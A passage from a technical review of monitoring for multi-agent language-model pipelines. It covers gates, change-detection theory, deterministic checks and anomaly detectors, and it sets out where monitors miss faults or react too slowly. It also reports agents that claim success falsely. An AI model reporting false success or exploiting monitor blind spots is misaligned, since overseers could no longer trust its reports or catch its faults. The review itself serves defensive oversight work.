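The last column, which divides the first set of percentages by the second, is an estimate that assumes every flagged error was still in the text. Detection does get worse along the chain, but less than it appears from the raw rates. Singh and Pawar use the 10.7% rate as evidence that errors become almost impossible to catch once the Writer has turned them into prose. But three quarters of the errors were gone by then, many because of the earlier gates, and the gate before the Reviewer flagged up to 44% of those that remained.

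The gates also tended to miss the same errors. Their individual miss rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If the misses were independent, 10.6% of the errors (the product of these rates) would have been missed by all three gates, but the actual figure was 23.1%. The gate before the Analyst missed 85 errors, and the two later gates caught only 5 of these. All three gates ran the same code, so a number in an unusual format or unit could get past each of them. A later gate would need a different method or different evidence to catch many more errors.

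The gate before the Writer may still have been useful because it repeated earlier corrections. The gate before the Analyst flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still present in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst must have kept many of the flagged figures. After the next gate flagged many of them again, the share fell to 24.6% in the Writer's output, compared with 65.9% without any gates. Singh and Pawar advise developers with a small budget to invest in the earliest gate first, which makes sense for detection but may underrate the value of repeating a correction. However, the count of errors in the Analyst's output is based on matching numbers, so it could include wrong figures that the Analyst mentioned only to reject.

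The gates added only about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. Quality appeared lower with the gates, which scored 3.93 compared with 4.44 for the end check. In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the next agent removed the wrong value without adding the right one, which left a gap in the report. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

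The size of the fall is also uncertain. Reports scored 4.16 with no checks and 4.44 with a check at the end, but the end check could not change the reports, so both sets were produced by the same process. The 0.28 difference between them suggests that a good part of the 0.51 fall could be noise.

### Actions that cannot be undone

An irreversible action sets a deadline for the monitor. Suppose the financial pipeline emails its report to investors as soon as the Reviewer approves it, 80 seconds into the run. The Researcher introduced the fault at 15 seconds, so the monitor and whatever acts on its alarm have 65 seconds to contain it. A response time of 11 or 51 seconds prevents the email, although at 51 seconds the Analyst and the Writer have already wasted their work, and a response time of 66 seconds is too late.

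If *D* is the time from the fault to the action and *L* is the loss that the action causes, the average loss per fault is

*L × P(R > D)*,

where a fault that the monitor never catches counts as having an infinite response time. The average response time does not appear in this formula. A monitor that usually responds in 10 seconds but needs more than 65 in 2% of cases fails to stop the email in that 2%. A monitor that always takes 50 seconds stops it every time. For irreversible actions, a reliable upper limit on the response time is therefore worth more than a good average.

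To explain what makes an action reversible, *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the changes the agent has made to the outside world. A system can always restore the context by cutting it back to an earlier point. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the context, and others have effects that a further action can undo exactly. For the rest, no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. An agent's tools determine which of these actions it can take, so a developer can list the dangerous ones before the run begins.

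Few systems provide for reversal, even where it is possible in principle. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and used the company's own model, Claude, to classify them. It found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread at random, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most runs would contain none and a few would contain many.

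The 0.8% figure is also an estimate, since Claude judged each call in isolation and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand or see what customers' systems did afterwards. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit files that are easy to restore. Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes, but the data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before much of that spread.

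### When speed matters little

If all the work is reversible, a delay wastes only the time and money needed to repeat it. In the four-agent chain, a 60-second response wastes three 20-second steps, so the report arrives about a minute late. The branching pipeline also loses about a minute, but it has to regenerate 39 outputs. A company that produces one internal draft a day may reasonably decide that repeating the work is cheaper than running a fast monitor.

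A slow monitor can keep up if the agents' steps are slow enough. The accountant's 15-minute check would finish before the next handoff if each agent took an hour. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes at their peak in early January 2026. If each turn ended in a handoff, 20 median turns would pass during the accountant's check, but the check would finish half an hour before a 45-minute turn ended. Long steps do not protect against irreversible actions, however, because an agent can send many emails in 45 minutes.

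Agents also correct some errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by single agents working on desktop and web tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of them. They corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48. Newer models recovered more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

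A monitor that stopped the agent at every error would therefore have interrupted many agents that were only a step or two from recovering. Waiting is also risky, because the agent might be in the half that don't recover. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, at the moment of the error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the agent's model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would persist. They did not intervene in any runs, so they cannot say whether acting on these predictions would lead to more completed tasks.

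Their results apply best to errors that have not yet reached a handoff. A single agent sees the effects of its own actions, such as text appearing in the wrong field, and can respond to them. The next agent in a pipeline often lacks this feedback, so a short wait is more likely to help before the handoff than after it.

A check at the end can replace much of the earlier checking if it can send the output back for repair. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line and check their own solutions once they have a complete candidate. Accuracy rose by 14.6 to 36.5 percentage points between that first candidate and the final solution, with an average of 25.4. Across the agents, success at repair had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of checking agents'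 work, using seven coding models. A separate critic that reviewed the finished work and guided a revision balanced accuracy and cost better than a gate the agent had to pass before finishing.

Much of this evidence comes from coding, where a checker can run the finished program and see whether it works. A financial report can't be tested that way, so a check at the end needs the accounts and a way to trace each conclusion back to them. It also has to identify the fault precisely, because sending back "the costs should be $40 million" would be more useful than "check the figures". When Gong and colleagues told a receiving agent exactly where the earlier agent's message was wrong, it corrected more answers than it did after a general warning, but pointing to the wrong place brought no improvement.

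## How quickly a monitor can be sure

One odd message is weak evidence of a fault, because healthy agents produce odd messages too. If a monitor stops a run at the first odd message, it will stop many healthy runs. Waiting for more evidence leads to fewer mistakes, but a fault can spread in the meantime.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a simulated stream of noisy numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. An alarm rule with a threshold of 2 detected the rise 60 numbers after it began. Halving the threshold made the rule more sensitive but caused a false alarm at number 112.

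Statisticians call this problem change detection. They developed the theory for factory quality control, and it gives a limit on how fast any monitor can be.

### Adding up weak evidence

Change detection assumes that a monitor's readings follow one pattern before a fault and another after it. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of healthy steps and 50% of the steps after a fault as suspicious, and marks the rest clean. A flag is five times as likely after a fault as before it (0.5/0.1), while a clean verdict is 0.56 times as likely (0.5/0.9). The natural logarithms of these ratios, +1.61 and −0.59, measure how strongly each verdict counts for or against a fault, and can be added across steps to combine the evidence.

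On healthy steps the evidence averages −0.37, and after a fault it averages +0.51. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, uses this difference. It keeps a running total *W*, updated at each step *n* with the new evidence *ℓ*:

*Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)*

The rule raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The total can never fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch cannot build up a large negative balance that would hide a later fault. In this example, the fault occurs at step 6:

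| Step | Verdict | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | Flag | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | Clean | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 4 | Clean | −0.59 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Clean | −0.59 | 0 |
| 6 (fault) | Flag | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 7 | Clean | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 8 | Flag | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 9 | Clean | −0.59 | 2.04 |
| 10 | Flag | +1.61 | 3.65 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm comes at step 10, on the fifth verdict since the fault. A threshold of 2.5 would have raised it at step 8, but a threshold of 1.5 would have caused a false alarm at step 2. The rule needs almost no computing time. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to an agent's telemetry, the routine measurements of its activity.

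### The shortest possible delay

The usual measure of a monitor's strictness is γ, the mean number of healthy steps between false alarms. A γ of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. A CUSUM threshold of ln γ guarantees a mean of at least γ, so a threshold of 3 guarantees a mean of about 20 healthy steps between false alarms, and a threshold of 6.9 guarantees a mean of about 1,000.

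After a fault, the total climbs by an average of *D* per step, where *D* is the average evidence in one reading. Reaching a threshold of ln γ therefore takes about ln γ / *D* steps. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that when γ is large, no rule can do appreciably better:

*delay ≥ about ln γ / D*

Lorden's measure of delay is pessimistic because it takes the average delay for a fault that occurs at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible series of readings. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is the best rule by this measure for every γ, not only for large ones (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). Both results assume independent readings with known patterns before and after the fault. Under those conditions, shortening the worst-case delay for a given γ requires more informative readings, because no other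 alarm rule can improve on CUSUM.

The formal name for *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D = Σ p₁(x) ln [p₁(x) / p₀(x)]*

Here *p₁(x)* is the probability of reading *x* after a fault, *p₀(x)* is its probability before one, and the sum runs over all possible readings. *D* is measured in nats. For a monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts, *D* depends only on how often it flags faulty steps and how often it flags healthy ones. The table gives the minimum number of verdicts for three such monitors.

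| Faulty steps flagged | Healthy steps flagged | *D* | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.5 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 2% | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With a *D* of 3.5 and a γ of 100, the floor is 1.3 observations. With a *D* of 0.5 and a γ of 1,000, it is about 14, which is more than many runs provide. The financial pipeline has four agents, so a monitor that gave one verdict per agent would have only four observations, far fewer than the 14 needed in the second case.

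Weak evidence slows a monitor more than a strict limit on false alarms does. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3/*D* steps to the floor, which is 4.6 steps for the weakest monitor in the table and less than one for the strongest. Verdict latency can matter even less. If each agent takes 20 seconds, the weakest monitor needs more than four minutes to reach a γ of 1,000, even if each verdict takes a millisecond. The strongest needs only two verdicts, so it would finish in under a minute even if each took 4 seconds.

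### Where the formula is only a guide

Lorden's bound is asymptotic, so it is exact only as γ grows without limit. At ordinary values of γ, a real detector can be faster than the bound. For continuous readings that follow a bell curve, *D* is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so a shift of one standard deviation gives a *D* of 0.5. The statistics program JMP lists a CUSUM chart that averages 465 readings between false alarms and 10.4 readings to detect such a shift, while the formula gives 12.3. For a short run, then, the formula is precise enough to show whether a monitor needs two steps or fifteen, but not whether it needs ten or twelve.

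The theory also assumes that a fault keeps producing unusual readings, which many faults in a pipeline do not. After the Researcher writes $30 million, the Analyst's arithmetic is correct and the Writer's prose is normal, so a monitor may find nothing odd in their steps. Singh and Pawar's later gates caught very few of the errors that the first gate missed. For a fault like this, *D* may be high at one step and close to zero afterwards, so waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting helps more with a fault that keeps affecting an agent's behaviour, such as a misread instruction that the agent follows at every step.

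### How close real detectors come

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared real detectors with Lorden's floor on 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. The detectors had to notice when a language model starts to hallucinate, which here means writing something that its source material does not support. Of the texts, 943 contained at least one hallucinated passage. For every token, the detectors received 33 measurements, including the probability that the model writing the text gave the token.

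Itkin estimated that these measurements carry about 3.5 nats per token, which gives a floor of 1.3 tokens at a γ of 100. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Mean delay for onsets caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
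| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information from one token to the next, so it can accumulate evidence much as CUSUM does. The two recurrent versions took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, and each caught under a third of the onsets. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so an average passage would have ended by the time of a typical alarm.

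These delays leave out the missed onsets, so Itkin also calculated the average counting each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text. This raised the average to between 56 and 66 tokens.

Some of those misses were premature alarms, because Itkin penalized a detector that fired before the hallucination began as heavily as one that never fired. Premature alarms must have been common, because the texts averaged about 120 tokens and the detectors raised a false alarm about every 100 tokens. This probably explains why the recall of the recurrent network with CUSUM rose from 19% to 32% when Itkin made the detector stricter by raising γ from 50 to 200.

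Most of the gap between the detectors and the floor comes from lost information. The floor applies to a detector that uses all the information in the 33 measurements, but the recurrent network reduces them to a single score per token, which carried only 0.78 nats. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of about two arises because the formula does not hold for short texts with strongly correlated neighbouring scores.

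Itkin tried several ways to recover the lost information. Rescaling the score did not change the rate, and reshaping it raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin also added a measurement that compared each sentence with five fresh answers from the same model. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of information to the input but did not make the detector faster.

One reason is that hallucination changed the spread of the measurements more than their average. A running total responds mainly to a change in the average, which accounted for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. Faster detection would therefore require measurements whose average shifts more when a hallucination begins. A larger network using the same measurements would probably not help much.

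The floor is uncertain because Itkin's estimate of *D* treats the measurements as independent and assumes that each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The paper's results show that the Gaussian assumption fits poorly, because a CUSUM detector built on it took about 41 tokens, longer than any other detector. An estimate without that assumption gave a *D* of about 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Correlation between neighbouring tokens would raise the floor further. The fastest detector still took about seven times as long as the 1.6-token floor.

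In an agent pipeline, a delay of 11 tokens would often do no harm, because the next agent reads nothing until the handoff. Missed onsets are a bigger problem, because a detector that misses 70% of hallucinations will let most of them reach the next agent, however quickly it catches the rest.

### False alarms over a whole run

False alarms accumulate over a run. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would flag 39% of healthy 50-step runs if the errors were independent, and fewer if they came in clusters. The share can never exceed 50%, whatever the pattern of errors.

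To flag only 5% of healthy 50-step runs, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step, or a γ of about 1,000. By Lorden's formula, this adds 4.6 steps to the delay of a monitor with a *D* of 0.5. Itkin similarly notes that flagging only 1% of clean texts would require a rate of about 0.01% per token, a hundredth of the rate in the experiment.

Even a monitor that usually scores bad runs higher than good ones can fail at such low false-alarm rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a test on four sets of agent tasks in which a strong ranking did not guarantee useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates. A strict alarm depends on the few healthy runs that look worst, and these have little effect on ranking quality averaged over all runs.

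No fixed CUSUM threshold can keep false alarms rare indefinitely. As Huang and Veeravalli (2025) point out in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as a run gets longer. They instead limit the chance of any false alarm during the run, and measure the delay that a detector exceeds only rarely. Their lower bound on this delay is roughly

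*[ln T + ln(1/δF) + ln(1 − δF − δD)] / K*

where *T* is the length of the run, *δF* is the permitted chance of a false alarm and *δD* is the permitted chance of a longer delay. *K* is another measure of the evidence per reading and is always larger than *D*. For a shift of one standard deviation *K* is 1, so a 50-step run with a *δF* of 5% and a *δD* of 10% has a floor of about 6.7 steps. A run ten times as long adds only 2.3 steps. This bound is also asymptotic, this time in the length of the run.

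Huang and Veeravalli's detector controls false alarms by raising its threshold as the run goes on. With one permitted setting and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold reaches 11.3 by step 50. If a fault raises the detector's statistic by an average of 0.5 per step, it would take about 23 steps to trigger the alarm, more than three times the floor. The threshold has to be higher because the detector must work for runs of unknown length.

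### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if someone runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. Running it after every new observation raises the rate, because each run is another chance for a false alarm.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in systems that use a language model as a judge. The judge repeatedly re-scored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled, to check whether its standards had drifted. One method, which Li describes as the usual practice in industry, ran a rolling z-test at the 5% level after every new score, comparing the recent average with a baseline. It raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

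An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm limit however often someone checks it. It works like a gambler who starts each run with $1 and bets at every step that something has gone wrong, at odds that would be fair if the run were healthy. With the monitor from the CUSUM example, each flag multiplies the gambler's money by 5 and each clean verdict multiplies it by 0.56. On a healthy step the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, which is 1, so the gambler expects to gain nothing. Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits how often it can become large by luck:

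*P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α*

An alarm at $20 therefore flags at most 5% of healthy runs, whatever their length.

This guarantee can make detection slower. In the ten-step run above, the gambler would have only 48 cents left when the fault occurred and about $18 after step 10, not quite enough for an alarm. CUSUM with a threshold of 3, the logarithm of 20, had already fired because its total restarted from zero. But that threshold guarantees only an average of 20 healthy steps between false alarms, whereas the betting test limits false alarms over the whole run.

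In Li's comparison, the betting test raised false alarms on 3% of drift-free streams, below its limit of 10%. It detected a real but subtle change, caused by a new version of the judge, in 97% of streams in the first dataset and 83% in the second. A relative of CUSUM, with a threshold tuned on drift-free data, detected the same change in 8% and 40%. The betting test's median delays ranged from 120 to 555 items, which is acceptable for tracking a judge over weeks but far too slow for a single agent run.

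*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to single runs. A verifier, such as a language-model judge, scores the run after each step. The system uses earlier runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely a series of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. This ratio takes the place of the gambler's money.

Because the ratio is an estimate, an alarm threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees the false-alarm limit. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and set a threshold that few of those runs exceeded. For a false-alarm limit of 5% with 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 successful runs, which must resemble the runs the monitor will later check. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a calibrated threshold can catch more failures than 1/α, but its guarantee could fail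 if the calibration sample is unrepresentative by chance.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, the methods gave these results with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Learned ratio, threshold based on 1/α | 84% | 41% |
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
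| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Only the last two methods stayed within the limit, and the learned ratio caught more than twice as many failures as the raw score. The learned ratio was also faster on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With a limit of 30%, it flagged failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

These limits are much looser than most operators would accept, and a 5% limit would catch fewer failures. In one setting on MATH, stopping the flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tries to improve this trade-off by building the requirements of a betting test into the monitor's training, with an adjustable error budget. Unlike a better threshold, which only makes better use of existing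 readings, this training could make the readings themselves more informative.

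## Fast checks that need no language model

Ordinary software can check a step in milliseconds because it compares a few fields or measurements instead of generating text. It can apply fixed rules, measure how far a run departs from healthy runs, or look for patterns that preceded past failures. Each approach misses some faults, and all of them can miss a plausible wrong number such as the Researcher's $30 million.

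### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check is a rule written in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. It takes an agent's output or proposed action, sometimes with a record to compare it against, and returns a pass or a fail.

The simplest rules look only at the shape of the data. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, describes a system whose agents write code to process tables. After each agent finishes, a rule-based monitor applies thresholds such as these:

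| Measurement | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Rows gained | 500% | – |
| Share of empty values | Up 20 points | – |
| Time the agent took | 60 s | 300 s |

Each agent also has a schema contract, which lists the columns its output should contain, their types and permitted values, and whether the number of rows should rise, fall or stay the same. Monitoring took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task, while the average task took 16 to 37 seconds, depending on the benchmark.

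In one task, an agent had to combine three files of hourly geomagnetic measurements that had no column names. Its code read the first row of data as column names, and the merged table grew to 260 times the expected length. The code raised no error and the columns looked plausible. The monitor flagged the growth on a trial sample of 100 rows, before the agent processed the full files.

Rules like these measure the quantity of data, not its meaning, so they can flag correct steps and miss errors. Averaging a year of hourly readings by month correctly turns 8,760 rows into 12, but this far exceeds the critical threshold for lost rows. In Khurana's tests, 18 failures occurred because agents included placeholder values such as 9999.99 in their calculations. The resulting tables can have the right number of rows and no empty values. Khurana's ablation tests removed other parts of the system but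 not the monitor, so they don't measure its recall or false-alarm rate.

Other rules check the content. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Sunny Dubey tested one that recomputes the total in an agent's answer from its tool results. It caught 60% of failures. Adding a coverage check, which confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required, raised this to 96%. Neither check flagged any of the 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, a behavioural monitor that looks for unusual activity caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs (17%).

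Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from these runs, so their results here are probably too optimistic. With the rules unchanged, the checks caught 54% of failures in 120 new runs, or 93% with the coverage check, and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. The tasks also suit the checks, since each has a total that code can recompute and a known list of required calls. An open-ended research task may have neither.

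A check that runs almost instantly can still have a long detection delay. For example, recomputing a total cannot expose a bad tool result until the end of the run, because the total appears only in the final answer. Another of Dubey's checks compares each tool result, as it arrives, with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, and in 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault. But it caught only 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, 44% of those with loops, and none of those with other types of injected fault.

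### Rules that consult the outside world

A rule can catch more failures if it can look up the current state of a database or file system. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four read-only checks in front of the tools used by an airline agent in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbade, and 78% of the agent's failures left the database wrong without producing an error. Before the agent cancelled a booking, one check read the record and blocked the cancellation if the fare rules, timing or insurance did not allow it.

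With the checks in place, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's improvement came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while another check was right only 5% of the time. Deterministic rules can be consistently wrong, so a developer needs to audit each one separately. They also add little where the tools already enforce their own policies, as Reddy and colleagues found in a retail version of the test.

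*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much the outside record contributes to checks on coding agents. Its program extracts the assumptions in a proposed action, such as "this file exists", and tests them against the actual project before the action runs. The paper compares this program with a version that flags every assumption without testing any, and with language-model judges that receive a summary of the project.

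| Method | Invalid actions caught | Valid actions flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72% | 6% | 1.5 ms |
| Same program without the project | 98% | 90% | 0.75 ms |
| Best judge (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 53% | 30% | 17.7 s |

Without access to the project, the program could detect that an action depended on a file but not whether the file existed. The median lookup took less than a millisecond, but the slowest 5% of StateMirror's checks took more than 300 milliseconds, and one took nearly 12 seconds.

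A 6% false-alarm rate per action could still be a problem. Shan and colleagues found that about 8% of an earlier sample of 120,801 tool calls were invalid. At that rate, roughly half of StateMirror's warnings would be false. The true proportion may be lower, because the "valid" actions in the test came from a search for signs of failure, and ordinary actions are probably easier to clear. Rules can also test only the conditions their authors anticipated, and about three quarters of the invalid actions StateMirror missed got through because it failed to extract the assumption in the first place.

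### Detectors that learn from healthy runs

An anomaly detector learns what healthy runs look like and flags deviations. It needs no examples of failure, so it suits a new pipeline with few or no past failures.

Dubey's behavioural monitor receives between 43 and 60 numbers at each step. They describe the wording of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and the agent's action, including which tool it used and whether the tool returned an error. A small recurrent network predicts the numbers for the next step. Most of the network is random and never changes, so fitting the rest to healthy runs takes only 1.7 seconds.

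The monitor then compares the prediction with what happened. The step's surprise is the error relative to the usual error in healthy runs. The monitor adds up the surprises with the CUSUM rule, subtracting a small allowance at each step so that ordinary variation does not build up. It keeps separate totals for wording, uncertainty and actions so that averaging does not hide a change in one of them. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold set using healthy runs.

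Preparing the measurements takes a median of 674 microseconds and scoring them takes about 200, so a check typically takes under a millisecond. Dubey's full evaluation covered 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, using three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor was best at detecting changes in behaviour. Depending on the dataset, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but no more than 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document, because an agent behaves much the same whether the document is right or wrong.

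When the monitor also received measurements of content, such as how well a result matched the query, detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% across ten datasets. Detection did not improve where the corruption left the text of the tool results unchanged.

### Why the detector needs time after the fault

Suppose a fault adds 2 to the running total at each step and the alarm threshold is 8. The alarm goes off at the fourth step. If the run ends after three steps, the total reaches only 6 and the monitor raises no alarm, even though every step looked slightly wrong. A detector without memory avoids this delay, but it can raise an alarm only if a single step is unusual enough on its own.

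In 1,002 runs with injected faults, Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a memoryless one that measured each step's distance from healthy steps. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On the datasets with the shortest runs, the memoryless monitor was better at ranking failed runs above healthy ones.

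Many real failures leave a monitor little time to catch them. Dubey also applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, an external collection with 1,882 runs long enough to use, of which 771 failed. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the fault, and neither monitor caught any of these. Only 7% of the failures had nine or more steps left after the fault. Of those, the accumulating monitor caught 51% and the memoryless one caught 17%.

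With a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the accumulating monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Yet its AUROC was 0.745. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitor ranked runs fairly well on average, but few failures scored high enough to trigger the alarm.

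### What counts as healthy changes with the system

An anomaly detector's definition of a healthy run is specific to the system it was fitted to. Dubey fitted the monitor to runs by Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. The AUROC was 0.527, barely above chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Refitting the monitor to healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that Llama's failures were detectable with a suitable baseline.

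Another test made a smaller change, running agents at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. Even a monitor calibrated at that temperature flagged 36% of healthy runs. Refitting the monitor takes seconds, but an operator first needs enough confirmed healthy runs, and may need new ones after every change of model, tool or setting.

A detector can also become less accurate when a different model writes the text an agent responds to. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that compared an agent's wording with the wording of successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when they changed the model that simulated the customer, even though they kept the agent's settings the same. In a pipeline, an agent responds to other agents instead of a customer, so replacing the Researcher's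 model could make a monitor that watches the Analyst less accurate.

Naagarajan and Streif also showed that simple measurements can account for much of a detector's apparent performance. In their main test set, counting the steps in a run gave an AUROC of 0.716, while the wording detector scored 0.551. A detector that read the agent's internal activations (the numbers inside its neural network) reached 0.787 without any extra model calls, but it requires access to the model's internals. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early. Only 11% contained a step that made the goal unreachable. An omission leaves little unusual activity to detect, so a rule that checks for the required calls may handle it better. In Dubey's tests, a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven runs that had silently stopped.

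High accuracy can also come from the way researchers define an anomaly. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on two multi-agent systems, a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. A detector trained only on normal runs was 96.5% accurate on the first and 89.6% on the second. A classifier also trained on labelled failures reached 98.0% and 94.8%. However, Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, and the detectors' 16 measurements included counts of steps and tools, so much of the task was to rediscover a rule that ordinary code could apply directly. Failures without loops or errors were harder to detect. In the stock-market data, the classifier missed 13 anomalies, and the detector trained only on normal runs missed the same 13 and three others.

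### Classifiers trained on past outcomes

An operator with records of which runs succeeded and which failed can train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier takes text or events from a run and returns a score, usually the estimated risk of failure.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used this approach to find false successes, in which an agent reports completing a task but the system's records show otherwise. The data included 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. The classifier counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to those that appear in most runs, and passes the counts through 300 small decision trees. One verdict takes 1.19 milliseconds, compared with about 4 seconds for a language-model judge.

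Advani then supposed that a person could review only a fixed share of the runs, starting with the most suspicious:

| Runs flagged | Recall, classifier | Recall, best judge | Precision, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 31% |

Precision is the share of flagged runs that were false successes. The judge's precision of 55% to 58% cannot be compared directly with the classifier's, because the two were measured on different mixes of runs. About half of the runs in the judge's comparison were false successes, while the classifier's figures imply a share of about 7%. With a 7% share, the judge's precision at the 5% level would be roughly 10%. Its recall would hardly change, so the different mixes do not explain the large gap in recall.

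The judges did badly because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, and false successes end with such a message. The classifier had learned from outcomes which patterns were associated with false success. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated personal apps, Advani gave both methods only the sequence of calls the agent had made. The classifier's AUROC was 0.95, while the best judge's was 0.54. In a typical false success, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and then reported success.

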